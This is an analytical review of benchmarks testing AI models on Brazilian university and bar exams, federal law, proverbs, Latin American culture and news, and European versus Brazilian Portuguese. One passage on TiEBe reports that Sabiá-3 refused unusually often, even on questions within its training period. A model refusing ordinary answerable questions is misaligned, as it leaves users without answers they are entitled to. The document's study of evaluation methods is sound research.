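*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the second stage of the USP and Unicamp entrance exams from 2022 to 2025. Sabiá-4, Maritaca AI's current model, broke each official answer into a list of points and then judged which points a model's answer covered. The share covered became a score from 0 to 10, so an answer about muscle contraction that covers two of three points gets 6.67. Among 21 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 9.10, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 8.92. Sabiá-4 itself got 8.60, and the weakest model, with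 11 billion parameters, got 4.18.

Sabiá-4 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it could have favored its own answers. To check its grading, two people graded a sample of 200 points by hand. Sabiá-4 agreed with one of them on 89.5% of the points and with the other on 87.0%, while the two people agreed with each other on 94.5%. The 89.5% overstates how well Sabiá-4 graded, because most points in the sample were evidently easy to earn. The reported kappa of 0.69, a measure that corrects for chance, implies that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. When Sabiá-4 erred, it was usually too generous. Any favoritism toward its own answers was not enough to change the top of the ranking, since it scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro in all nine subjects, including Portuguese and history. But the sample covers only eleven subquestions, too few to rule out a moderate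 bias.

Brazilian law graduates must pass the bar association (OAB) exam to practice. The first stage has 80 multiple-choice questions. In the second, candidates choose one of seven areas of law, draft a legal document worth five points and answer four questions worth 1.25 points each. They need at least 6 out of 10 points to pass, and 20% to 45% do so in a typical edition.

*Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) introduces OAB-Bench, which has 105 questions from 21 complete exams across three editions of this second stage. OpenAI's o1 graded the answers using the examiners' guidelines.

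| Model | Average score | Exams passed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.93 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 6.87 | 18 |
| Sabiá-3 | 6.55 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.21 | 5 |

To check the judge, Pires and colleagues had o1 grade three exams by real candidates whose official grades were known. It gave 9.80 to a perfect exam, 8.15 to one that the examiners had also given 8.15, and 7.50 to one that had barely passed with 6.10. All three candidates had passed, so the check can't show whether o1 would fail a bad exam. If o1 overgraded every exam by 1.4 points, as it did the one near the pass mark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed 16 exams and GPT-4o only 9. That assumption is pessimistic and based on a single exam, but it shows how much the pass counts depend on the judge. The models also had no length limit, whereas candidates have 150 lines for the document and 30 for each question.

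Scores are lower on exams that select judges. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) contains 74 questions from eight such exams held between 2023 and 2025. In 16 of the questions, the candidate must write a complete civil or criminal judgment. Four of the 23 models tested also graded the answers, including their own, and the average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97. Gemini 3 Pro came first, and Sabiá-4 was eighth with 5.03.

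Brazil's National Council of Justice requires candidates for judge to score at least 6 out of 10 on each judgment they draft (Resolution 75/2009). Five models averaged more than 6 over all the questions, but some of them might still fail the drafting part, because the judgments were harder than the other questions. The average over all the models was 3.89 for civil judgments, 4.39 for criminal ones and 4.68 for the other questions.

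The four judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. They also gave almost full marks to answers that GPT-5.2 wrote with access to the grading guidelines, so they do recognize complete answers. But the judges could still share a bias, such as one toward long, formal prose, and no human examiner has graded the answers.

### Sabiá-4 on exams and on federal law

*Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest contrast between a Brazilian model and the global ones. Maritaca AI published it in February 2026 with Jusbrasil, a Brazilian legal information company. The report compares Sabiá-4 with models that Google and OpenAI released in late 2025, with those models set to reason at length before answering.

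| Test | Sabiá-4 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen multiple-choice exams | 86.6% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Brazilian federal laws | 97.4% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| OAB-Bench (0–10) | 7.49 | 8.90 | 8.73 |
| Magis-Bench (0–10) | 5.08 | 7.48 | 6.99 |

The thirteen exams include ENEM, the first stage of the bar exam, the accountants' certificate and the exam for doctors with foreign degrees. All took place after the cutoff of Sabiá-4's training data. Sabiá-4 made more than two and a half times as many mistakes as Gemini 3 Pro on these exams, but fewer than a quarter as many on the laws.

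In the law test, a model either receives a passage and picks the law it comes from among five options, or receives the name of a law and picks the right passage. Brazil has more than 50,000 federal laws, decrees and similar acts, and the sample includes obscure ones. The result should be treated with caution because Maritaca AI made the test itself and had not yet published it when it reported the scores, so nobody outside could check the questions. The test also closely matches Sabiá-4's extra training, which included a collection of Brazilian legal text. That collection probably contained many federal laws, and predicting their text teaches a model to recognize passages from them. This is a legitimate way to learn the law, but it makes the test especially favorable to Sabiá-4.

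Sabiá-4 scored 97.4% on the laws, up from 77.8% for Sabiá-3.1, but its score on the thirteen exams rose only from 82.4% to 86.6%. The legal training evidently taught Sabiá-4 a great deal of law, but identifying the statute a passage comes from is different from applying that statute to a case. Sabiá-4 trails both global models by more than a point on OAB-Bench and by about two points on Magis-Bench. Maritaca AI researchers helped build both benchmarks, so a bias against their own model is unlikely.

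The size of the gaps also depends on how much the global models reason. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 gets 88.0% on the exams, only 1.4 points more than Sabiá-4, which can't reason this way. Most of GPT-5.2's lead therefore seems to come from reasoning rather than from better Portuguese or more knowledge. The same can't be said of Gemini 3 Pro, which gets 93.3% on the exams even on its low reasoning setting. On the laws, however, that setting lowers its score from 88.6% to 74.9%.

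These comparisons are somewhat dated. Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4, OpenAI has released GPT-5.4 and, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's strongest public model is now Claude Fable 5.2. Any of these models may have narrowed Sabiá-4's lead on Brazilian laws. Sabiá-4's gap on written exams has probably not closed, since it still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on BLUEX v2.

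### Proverbs

Schools and law faculties teach only a part of what Brazilians know. Almeida, Bonás and Santos (2025), in *BRoverbs*, tried to test something more everyday, the understanding of proverbs. They collected 193 of them from Brazilian websites and had GPT-4 write three short stories to illustrate each one without quoting it. After correcting the stories by hand, they turned them into two tasks:

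- given a proverb, choose the story that fits it from five;
- given a story, choose the proverb that fits it from five.

For *O que vem fácil, vai fácil* ("easy come, easy go"), the correct story is about a man who wins a fortune gambling, spends it on parties and ends up in debt.

The accuracies below are averages over the two tasks. Guessing would earn 20%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% |
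| Sabiá-3 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% |
| Sabiá-7B | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23% |
| Tucano 2.4B | 19% |

The commercial models already had almost no room to improve in 2025. Choosing the right proverb for a story was usually easier than choosing the right story for a proverb. Llama 3 8B scored 75% on the first task and 48% on the second, perhaps because a familiar saying is easy to spot in a list.

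BRoverbs adds figurative language to what exams cover, and it requires no calculation, where models lose most of their exam points. It is less convincing as a test of Brazilian culture. One published question includes "All roads lead to Rome" and "Don't judge a book by its cover" among its options, and a model could know both from English. Many other proverbs can be worked out from their literal meaning. The researchers also dropped a line from a well-known children's rhyme, *Batatinha quando nasce*, because they couldn't agree on what it meant. Sayings peculiar to Brazil, like this one, are probably the hardest to turn into questions with one right answer.

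Two design choices make high scores easier to get. The wrong options were chosen at random, so they usually have nothing to do with the story. The researchers also rechecked the questions that at least one of four commercial models had got wrong, about 12% of the total, and changed roughly a third of those. Removing faulty questions is sensible, but rechecking only the ones that models failed can only raise those models' scores.

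The low scores are also hard to interpret. Tucano was trained only on Portuguese text, so it has very likely seen many of these proverbs, yet it did no better than guessing. In PoETa v2, Almeida and colleagues reported Tucano's results separately because it responded differently to prompts that contain worked examples, and BRoverbs uses such prompts. Its score may therefore reflect trouble with the test's format rather than ignorance of the proverbs.

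### How much of an exam is about Brazil

High scores on Brazilian exams could mean that the gaps have closed, or that the exams mostly test things students learn everywhere. In Alvorada-Bench, 54% of the questions are in mathematics or the natural sciences. Humanities questions need not be about Brazil either. One in ENEM 2022 describes two sisters, born in Lebanon to Syrian parents, whom neither country would register, and asks for the word for people without a nationality.

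BLUEX labels the questions that require knowledge of Brazilian history, literature, geography or culture. These make up 89 of the 638 text-only questions, or about 14%, so even a large gap in local knowledge would hardly affect the overall score. A model that got 95% on the other questions but only 70% on the Brazilian ones would still score 91.5% overall.

Their separate scores for these questions are therefore more useful than the total. GPT-4 got 85.4% on them, well above its 74.8% on the whole set, which seems to suggest that it knew Brazil particularly well. But the Brazilian questions rarely involve mathematics, the weak point of models in 2023. Taking out the 188 questions that require mathematical reasoning gives a fairer comparison:

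| Model | All questions | Without mathematics | Brazilian knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| Sabiá 65B | 63.2% | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 70.9% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA 65B | 54.2% | 65.6% | 65.2% |

For three of the four models, the advantage on Brazilian questions disappears without becoming a large deficit. Sabiá 65B, which is LLaMA 65B with extra training in Portuguese, improved about as much on the other non-mathematical questions as on the Brazilian ones. Similarly, the 21 models in BLUEX v2 averaged 8.30 on subquestions that require Brazilian knowledge, 8.32 in history and 7.52 on mathematical reasoning. The models apparently know the Brazilian material in the school syllabus about as well as the rest of the syllabus.

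That result is real but limited, because the syllabus consists of the best-documented facts about Brazil, many of which English reference works also cover. Godoy also concludes that models understand the novelist Machado de Assis as readily as Shakespeare. Alvorada-Bench can't support that conclusion, because the models' high humanities score also covers philosophy and world history, and the benchmark has no comparable questions about English literature.

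The law test goes well beyond the syllabus, and the global models missed 11% to 14% of its questions. Even this result doesn't show a gap in local knowledge, because that would require comparable questions about another country. Gemini 3 Pro might do just as badly at matching obscure acts of the US Congress to their text, which Laitz and colleagues did not test.

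## Questions about Latin American culture and events

Unlike the Brazilian exams, three tests cover several countries, so their scores can be compared between places. LatamQA covers the culture of Latin American countries and Spain, TiEBe covers news events in 22 countries, and BLEnD has models answer the same questions about daily life that people in many countries answered first. In TiEBe and BLEnD, models answer questions about the United States much more accurately than questions about most other countries. It is less clear whether they also do better on Spain than on Latin America, and that depends on how well the questions about each match.

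### From Wikipedia articles to multiple-choice questions

Karmim and colleagues built LatamQA in six steps:

1. They started from the Wikipedia category on each country's culture, such as "Cultura de Chile", and collected its articles and subcategories, then the articles and subcategories inside those, down to five levels. For Spain they stopped at three levels because there were so many more articles.
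2. A sociologist removed irrelevant subcategories, such as the one on the Spanish language in general and those listing the former pupils of particular schools. This left about 154,000 articles.
3. The researchers labeled 500 articles by hand as culturally relevant, purely descriptive (a list of the songs on an album, for example) or irrelevant. They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort the rest. When it marked an article as relevant, it was right 87.5% of the time.
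4. The OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b wrote questions and answers from each remaining article. Its instructions were to choose the most widely recognized cultural element in the article and to use only facts stated there.
5. The same model wrote three wrong options for each question, meant to fool someone who had read the article quickly. It could, for example, swap in another name or date from the same text.
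6. Machine translation produced English versions of the Spanish and Portuguese questions.

The result is 23,499 questions on 20 countries (counting Puerto Rico). One asks what a *machi* does among the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina (she is a healer and religious figure). Another asks on which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay traditionally eat gnocchi (the 29th).

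Two experts rated 100 of the questions and found 98 relevant to culture. A separate check of 100 answers found that the article supported all of them. Neither check measured how hard the questions are, which matters a great deal when comparing countries.

### Spain and Latin America

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would earn 25%.

| Model | Spain, in Spanish | Latin America, in Spanish | Spain, in English | Latin America, in English | Brazil, in Portuguese | Brazil, in English |
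|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 69.2 | 80.5 | 64.5 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| Mistral-small | 84.3 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.1 | 68.8 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-medium | 87.1 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.0 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
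| Mistral-large | 87.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| PatagonIA | 86.9 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 76.8 |

All nine models did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America. In Spanish, the gap ranges from 2.2 percentage points for Mistral-large to 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and averages 6.3. GPT-4.1-mini got 88.0% on Spain and 81.5% on Latin America, so its error rate was about 50% higher on Latin America.

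Spain's lead is about as large when the questions are in English, so it must come from what the questions are about or how hard they are, not from models reading the Spanish of Spain more easily. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026), most of the ten models tested also did best on regional vocabulary from Spain.

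Models scored an average of 2.2 points lower on Portuguese questions about Brazil than on Spanish questions about Latin America. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of place, because the Brazilian questions come from Portuguese Wikipedia and the others from Spanish Wikipedia.

Karmim and colleagues also compared countries within Latin America and found some easier than others for most models. Larger models generally did better. The largest Mistral model was 5 to 8 points more accurate than the smallest for most of the big countries, with Mexico as an exception. For Costa Rica, Honduras and Ecuador, however, Mistral-medium slightly beat Mistral-large.

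These exceptions are probably due to chance, because the smaller countries have few questions. Honduras has 180, so a score of 85% there has a margin of error of about 5 points. Mexico has 4,893, so its margin is about 1 point. A ranking of all 20 countries would therefore be unreliable for Honduras, Puerto Rico, Panama and the Dominican Republic, which have fewer than 250 questions each.

The number of questions per country also reflects how unevenly Wikipedia covers the region. Uruguay has 991 questions, more than Honduras, which has roughly three times as many people.

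### The local language and a regional model

Karmim and colleagues draw two conclusions that their own table doesn't fully support.

On the Spanish-language questions about Latin America, all nine models scored higher in Spanish than in English, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On the Brazilian questions, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 scored higher in English, but by less than one point, so these three did about equally well in both languages. The paper's claim that all models do better in the local language therefore doesn't hold for the Brazilian questions.

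Llama is also an exception on questions about Spain, where it scored 80.5% in English and 76.0% in Spanish. But on questions about Latin America it did 4.7 points better in Spanish, so weak Spanish can't explain both results. One of the figures may be wrong.

The English questions are machine translations, so the advantage of the local language is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

Karmim and colleagues also conclude that PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish from the Chilean institute ISCI and the company WideLabs, does not outperform general-purpose models such as Mistral-medium or GPT-4.1-mini. It scored lower than Mistral-medium in all six columns. But it scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini in all four Latin American columns, and lower in both columns on Spain. Its leads over GPT-4.1-mini are small, and the half-point lead in Spanish could easily be chance.

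Still, PatagonIA's gap between questions about Spain and questions about Latin America, both asked in Spanish, is 4.9 points, against 6.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. This is what one would expect if regional training had helped a little, but Mistral-large, which has no regional specialization, has a gap of only 2.2 points. A more direct test of regional training would compare PatagonIA with the model it started from on the 2,469 questions about Chile. LatamGPT, the larger regional project, has no scores in the table yet, but its developers have built two tests, CHOCLO and Trueque.

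### Are the questions about Spain easier?

The higher scores on questions about Spain could come from how Karmim and colleagues collected the articles. Articles three levels below "Cultura de España" are likely to be about broader and better-known subjects than articles five levels below "Cultura de Bolivia". If so, the questions about Spain are easier, and the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in scores. Food and drink also make up a larger share of the questions about Spain.

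Comparing two models partly solves this problem, because both answered the same questions. Mistral-large scored 2.2 points higher on Spain than on Latin America, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 6.5 points higher. If Mistral-large would do no better on Latin America than on Spain when the questions are equally hard, easier questions about Spain explain at most 2.2 points of its gap. If they helped GPT-4.1-mini by the same amount, at least 4.3 points of its gap would remain with equally hard questions.

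The two models scored nearly the same on Spain (88.0% and 87.6%), but Mistral-large was 3.9 points ahead on Latin America. A difference in difficulty alone wouldn't normally produce that pattern, although easier questions help all models only roughly equally.

Difficulty is hard to match properly, even by selecting articles with similar numbers of readers or translations. Latin American subjects may have fewer of both because the internet covers the region less, and choosing only the well-covered ones would remove the gap that the test is supposed to measure.

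A better measure of how hard the questions are is how well local people answer them. If Bolivians answered the Bolivian questions about as well as Spaniards answered the Spanish ones, the two sets would be about equally hard in the sense that matters to users. Karmim and colleagues report no human scores.

Another problem is that Wikipedia is a standard source of training data. The models were probably trained on many of the articles behind the questions, so LatamQA mostly measures how well they recall them. It also leaves out whatever Wikipedia doesn't cover, such as a Honduran custom with no article. The test therefore probably understates how much weaker the models' knowledge is of the countries Wikipedia covers least.

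### News events by country

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from news articles linked on Wikipedia's pages of notable events by country and year. The researchers collected these pages for 22 countries, four of them in Latin America (Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia), from 2015 to April 2025, along with a set of events of worldwide importance. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote questions in English from the linked articles and translated them into each country's main language. This produced 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 in other languages.

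Nine models answered the questions without multiple-choice options, and DeepSeek-V3 graded their answers. On a sample of 200 answers, its grades matched a human's 88.5% of the time. It accepted 53.0% of the sampled answers, while the human accepted 58.5%.

The models scored at least 20 points lower on questions about 12 of the 22 countries than on questions about the United States. The largest gap, 41 points, was for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some of the gap could come from events too recent to be in the models' training data, so Almeida and colleagues repeated the comparison using only events before 2023. The gap was still at least 20 points for nine countries, and the largest was 40 points.

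The language of the question affected accuracy much less than the place the question was about. In 10 of the 16 countries where English is not the main language, switching to the local language changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average. The largest drops were in Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia.

Almeida and colleagues compared each country's average accuracy on events before 2023 with the size of its economy in 2015. The rank correlation was 0.73 for questions in English and 0.77 for questions in local languages. Population had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.15 in English and 0.02 in local languages).

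With only 22 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Almeida and colleagues suggest that richer countries are better represented in training data. That is likely, but the correlation with GDP doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the foreign press paying more attention to large economies.

The Latin American results rest on very different numbers of questions. This table counts the questions in English.

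| Country | All questions | Events before 2023 | Margin of error before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 982 | 830 | ±3 points |
| Brazil | 537 | 368 | ±5 points |
| Argentina | 135 | 61 | ±13 points |
| Colombia | 115 | 46 | ±14 points |

(The margins are for a model that gets half the answers right.)

A 10-point gap between Colombia and Argentina before 2023 would therefore mean little. The Mexican figure is more precise, but it mostly measures knowledge of events from 2018 to 2020, which 730 of the 982 questions are about.

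Question difficulty is a problem here too, but it probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Wikipedia's yearly pages list 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 155 for Colombia. Presumably, the Colombian list contains mostly major news, while the British list also includes minor events. The Colombian questions should then be easier on average, and the gaps for countries with short lists would be larger if the events were equally important.

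TiEBe doesn't show whether a Brazilian model knows more about Brazilian events, because Sabiá-3 refused to answer unusually often, even about events from before its training ended, and refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-4.1 scored highest overall, 14 points ahead of GPT-4o, but it was only 2 points ahead on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from newer training data. For the same reason, scores on the most recent events are a poor guide to how models available in late 2026 would perform.

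### Daily life in Mexico and Ecuador

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on everyday facts that Wikipedia rarely includes, such as what children eat at school or when people leave work. Its 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work came from residents of 16 countries and regions, and five people in each place answered every question for that place. Mexico is the only Latin American country included. In the short-answer version, a model's answer is correct if it contains any answer that the local people gave.

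This design does more than LatamQA to match questions between places, because everyone gets the same ones. Myung and colleagues report that GPT-4 did 4.35 points worse on Mexico than on Spain. Their tables, however, give a gap of 1.55 points in Spanish (79.00 against 77.45) and 4.76 in English. Over all 17 models in the tables, the averages are:

| Language of the questions | Spain | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
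| Spanish | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| English | 59.0 | 58.0 |

Karmim and colleagues cite BLEnD as agreeing with their finding that models know Spain better, but the agreement is weak, since seven of the 17 models did better on Mexico than on Spain when tested in Spanish. Models averaged 79 on the United States and about ten points lower on both Spain and Mexico.

The same question can be harder to answer about one country than about another. Mexicans gave an average of 4.41 different answers per question and Spaniards 3.89, so a model had more possible correct answers about Mexico. If the lists of accepted answers were equally long, Spain's lead would probably be somewhat larger. Five people is also a very small sample for Mexico, and Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of five came from the same area.

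In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more combinations of language and place, including Ecuador, and ran a competition on the old and new questions. One team's system got 99.8% on the old Mexican short-answer questions, where most other teams got 60% to 70%, but 69.8% on the new Spanish questions about Ecuador. The organizers suspect that some commercial models had trained on the earlier version, which has been public since 2024, so scores on the old questions are no longer a reliable guide.

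On short-answer questions about Ecuador, GPT-4.1 scored 53.2% in Spanish and 61.2% in English. The English score is close to GPT-4.1's average of 59.5% over all the new data. The Spanish score may be too low, since most other systems did better in Spanish than in English.

Exact-match grading also rejects some good answers. When one team had people regrade its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. Exact-match grading probably lowers Spanish scores too, though nobody has measured by how much.

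Other ways of scoring free answers can be much worse. Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025), in *Advancing Equitable AI*, asked six models 54 questions about Latin America and measured, among other things, how often the answers used keywords associated with the region. ChatGPT scored 0.292. The answers from 12 Latin Americans, combined into two sets, scored 0.062 and 0.021. Someone who lives in Ecuador has little reason to keep mentioning Latin America, so a high score may mean that the writer is an outsider. The study's other measures are also too imprecise to rank models, because it had so few questions and respondents.

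### Answering by elimination

Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade, but a model can get them right without knowing the answer. In BLEnD's multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. A model asked about a common snack in Ecuador can get it right by recognizing that the other three snacks are Japanese, Greek and Korean.

GPT-4.1 got 99.2% on Ecuador in this format, but only 53% to 61% when it had to produce the answer itself. It got 94.8% on Mexico, 95.4% on Spain and 95.2% on the United States. Its score on Ecuador was probably higher because the wrong options were easier to rule out, not because it knows Ecuador better than the United States.

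The wrong options in LatamQA are harder to dismiss because they often come from the same article or region. But a language model wrote them, and subtle signs, such as vaguer wording, may give them away. One could check by showing a model the four options without the question and seeing whether it picks the right one more than 25% of the time. Karmim and colleagues report no such check.

A simple calculation shows how much elimination could matter. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among the options it can't rule out. Then

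score = k + (1 − k) / number of options left

GPT-4.1-mini answered 81.5% of the questions about Latin America correctly and 88.0% of those about Spain. If it guesses among all the options when it doesn't know the answer, it knows 75% of the answers on Latin America and 84% on Spain, a gap of 9 points. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it knows 63% and 76%, a gap of 13 points. So when the model eliminates options equally well for both places, the gap in scores is smaller than the gap in knowledge. When it eliminates them better for one place, as it apparently did for Ecuador, it can score higher on the place it knows less about.

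## Tests that separate national varieties of Portuguese and Spanish

The tests described so far rarely penalize a model for answering in the wrong country's Portuguese or Spanish. A reader in Lisbon will understand an answer written for Brazil, but a Portuguese school or newspaper would have to edit it before using it. Researchers in Portugal have therefore built tests that score which variety a model uses, and a study of Spanish vocabulary does something similar for 21 countries.

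### How European and Brazilian Portuguese differ

| Meaning | Portugal | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| bus | autocarro | ônibus |
| refrigerator | frigorífico | geladeira |
| driver's license | carta de condução | carteira de motorista |
| I am reading | estou a ler | estou lendo |
| my name is | chamo-me | me chamo |
| you (to a friend) | tu | você, in most of the country |

European and Brazilian Portuguese differ most visibly in vocabulary, but differences in grammar come up more often. In Portugal the pronoun normally follows the verb in a simple statement (*chamo-me*), while Brazilians usually put it before the verb. For an action in progress, Brazilians use the gerund (*lendo*) and most Portuguese use *a* with the infinitive (*a ler*). Replacing a few words is therefore not enough to convert a text. In *ALBA*, Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026) give models the Brazilian sentence "Valeu,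 cara. A gente leva ele junto" ("Thanks, man. We'll take him along") and ask for a European version. Someone from Portugal might write "Obrigado, pá. Levamo-lo connosco", which keeps only the verb *levar*.

Brazil accounts for a far larger share of the Portuguese-language web than Portugal. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which introduces a collection of 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese, reports that most multilingual collections treat Portuguese as one language, so Brazilian text dominates them. After *estação de* ("station"), a model will favor whichever word came next most often in its training text, and this preference can be stronger in its answers than in the data. If a model always writes the most likely word, as models do in some of the tests below, a 60–40 split between the Brazilian *trem* and the European *comboios* ("train" and "trains") becomes *trem* every time.

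The same imbalance affects translation software, and therefore the tests translated with it. Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026) found in *CLARIN-PT-LDB* that Google's basic translation service offers only generic "Portuguese", which comes out Brazilian, so they had to use the advanced service to get European Portuguese.

### Four tests published with AMALIA

AMALIA is the Portuguese model that its developers made by training EuroLLM-9B further, partly on pages from Portugal's web archive. Simplício and colleagues published it with four new tests:

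- *PT-Completions* is the set of 70 fill-in sentences, each with a European and a Brazilian option. The score is the share of sentences for which the model picks the European one.
- *P3B3* consists of conversations about everyday matters such as transport and shopping. The user's messages avoid words that belong to one country, and an LLM judge rates each reply from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 10 (fully European). The tables show this as 0 to 100.
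- *ALBA* has 800 questions about language, 100 in each of eight areas, including grammar, proverbs, regional words and word games. An LLM judge rates the answers from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 becomes a score of 0 and a rating of 5 a score of 100.
- *PT Exams* has about 1,800 multiple-choice and 1,800 open questions from Portugal's national secondary-school exams of 2006 to 2023, in six subjects. For written answers, Simplício and colleagues used only the 336 open questions from the exam in Portuguese, which an LLM judge marked with the official criteria.

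Simplício and colleagues describe P3B3 as 200 conversations, but the version in *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) has 74 conversations, with 203 user messages in total.

| Model | PT-Completions | P3B3, told to write pt-PT | ALBA | Exams, multiple choice | Exams, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 58.6 | 70.5 | 38.5 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| AMALIA, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 91.3 | 37.1 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
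| AMALIA, final | 67.1 | 95.9 | 43.6 | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.4 | 88.3 | 51.1 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 28.6 | 18.9 | 49.8 | 82.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 66.7 | 53.8 |

(The final AMALIA went through one more stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.)

AMALIA did best on the two tests of the language variety itself. It trailed Google's somewhat larger Gemma 3 12B and the slightly smaller Qwen 3 8B on linguistic knowledge and school subjects.

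### A default preference and an inability

Gemma 3 12B chose the European option in only 15 of the 70 sentences. A model guessing at random would choose it between 27 and 43 times in about 95% of trials, so Gemma's choices evidently favor the Brazilian forms. It still seems able to write European Portuguese, since its replies scored 88.3 on P3B3, where the prompt specified that variety, not far below AMALIA's 95.9.

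PT-Completions measures which variety a model uses when none is specified, and P3B3 with an instruction measures whether it can write European Portuguese. Gemma defaults to Brazilian Portuguese but can write both varieties. Simplício and colleagues evidently trust that ability, since they used a larger version of Gemma 3 to write much of AMALIA's Portuguese training material. Qwen 3 8B also prefers Brazilian forms, but it scored only 18.9 when told to write European Portuguese, so an instruction is not enough to correct its default.

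Ferreira and colleagues used the same conversations to test which variety of Portuguese each model writes by default and how well it can write each variety when asked. They ran each model with no instruction about the variety, with an instruction to write Brazilian Portuguese, and with an instruction to write European Portuguese. A higher score means the model's Portuguese is more European.

| Model | No instruction | Told to write Brazilian | Told to write European |
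|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

Sabiá-4 writes mostly European Portuguese when asked to, even though its Brazilian developers trained it for Brazilian users. AMALIA is worse at switching the other way. It still scored 34.8 when told to write Brazilian Portuguese, so it would be a poor choice for a company that serves Brazil and Portugal with one model.

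For a model like Gemma, the easiest fix is to ask for European Portuguese in the prompt. This works less well for weaker models. Ferreira and colleagues gave the instruction only in the first message, and models that started with a low European score usually drifted further toward Brazilian Portuguese over the next two replies. Linguists who read some of the replies found hybrids that combined Brazilian grammar with a few European words.

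The newest general-purpose models have defaults near the middle of the scale, which Ferreira and colleagues call more balanced. An average of 50 could mean that half the replies are fully European and half fully Brazilian, or that each reply mixes the two, which a reader in Lisbon would find worse. The user's messages may also not be entirely neutral. One begins "O meu carro" ("my car"), with an article that the Portuguese normally use and Brazilians often drop. Newer models may have become better at picking up such hints, which would be a different improvement from a balanced default.

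The ratings come from Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the models under test. Ferreira and colleagues compared its ratings with those of two linguists on 200 replies. On the ten-point scale, the linguists differed from each other by 2.1 points on average, and Gemini 3 Flash differed from the human ratings by 1.6. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave nearly the same scores, including 98.7 for Gemini 3 Flash on European Portuguese, so Gemini 3 Flash doesn't seem to have rated its own replies too highly.

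P3B3 scores in the lower half of the scale are less dependable. Llama 3.1 8B, told to write European Portuguese, scored 27.8 in tests by Simplício and colleagues and 47.7 in tests by Ferreira and colleagues, who used a different judge and apparently a different version of P3B3. AMALIA scored 95.9 in both. P3B3 can therefore identify the models that write good European Portuguese, but it ranks the others only roughly.

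### How much 70 sentences can show

The fine-tuned AMALIA beat EuroLLM-9B, the model it started from, by 71.4% to 58.6% on PT-Completions. That looks like a clear gain from training on European Portuguese, but it amounts to nine sentences. With so few, the choice of sentences matters a good deal. The usual margin of error, for a share p of n sentences, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

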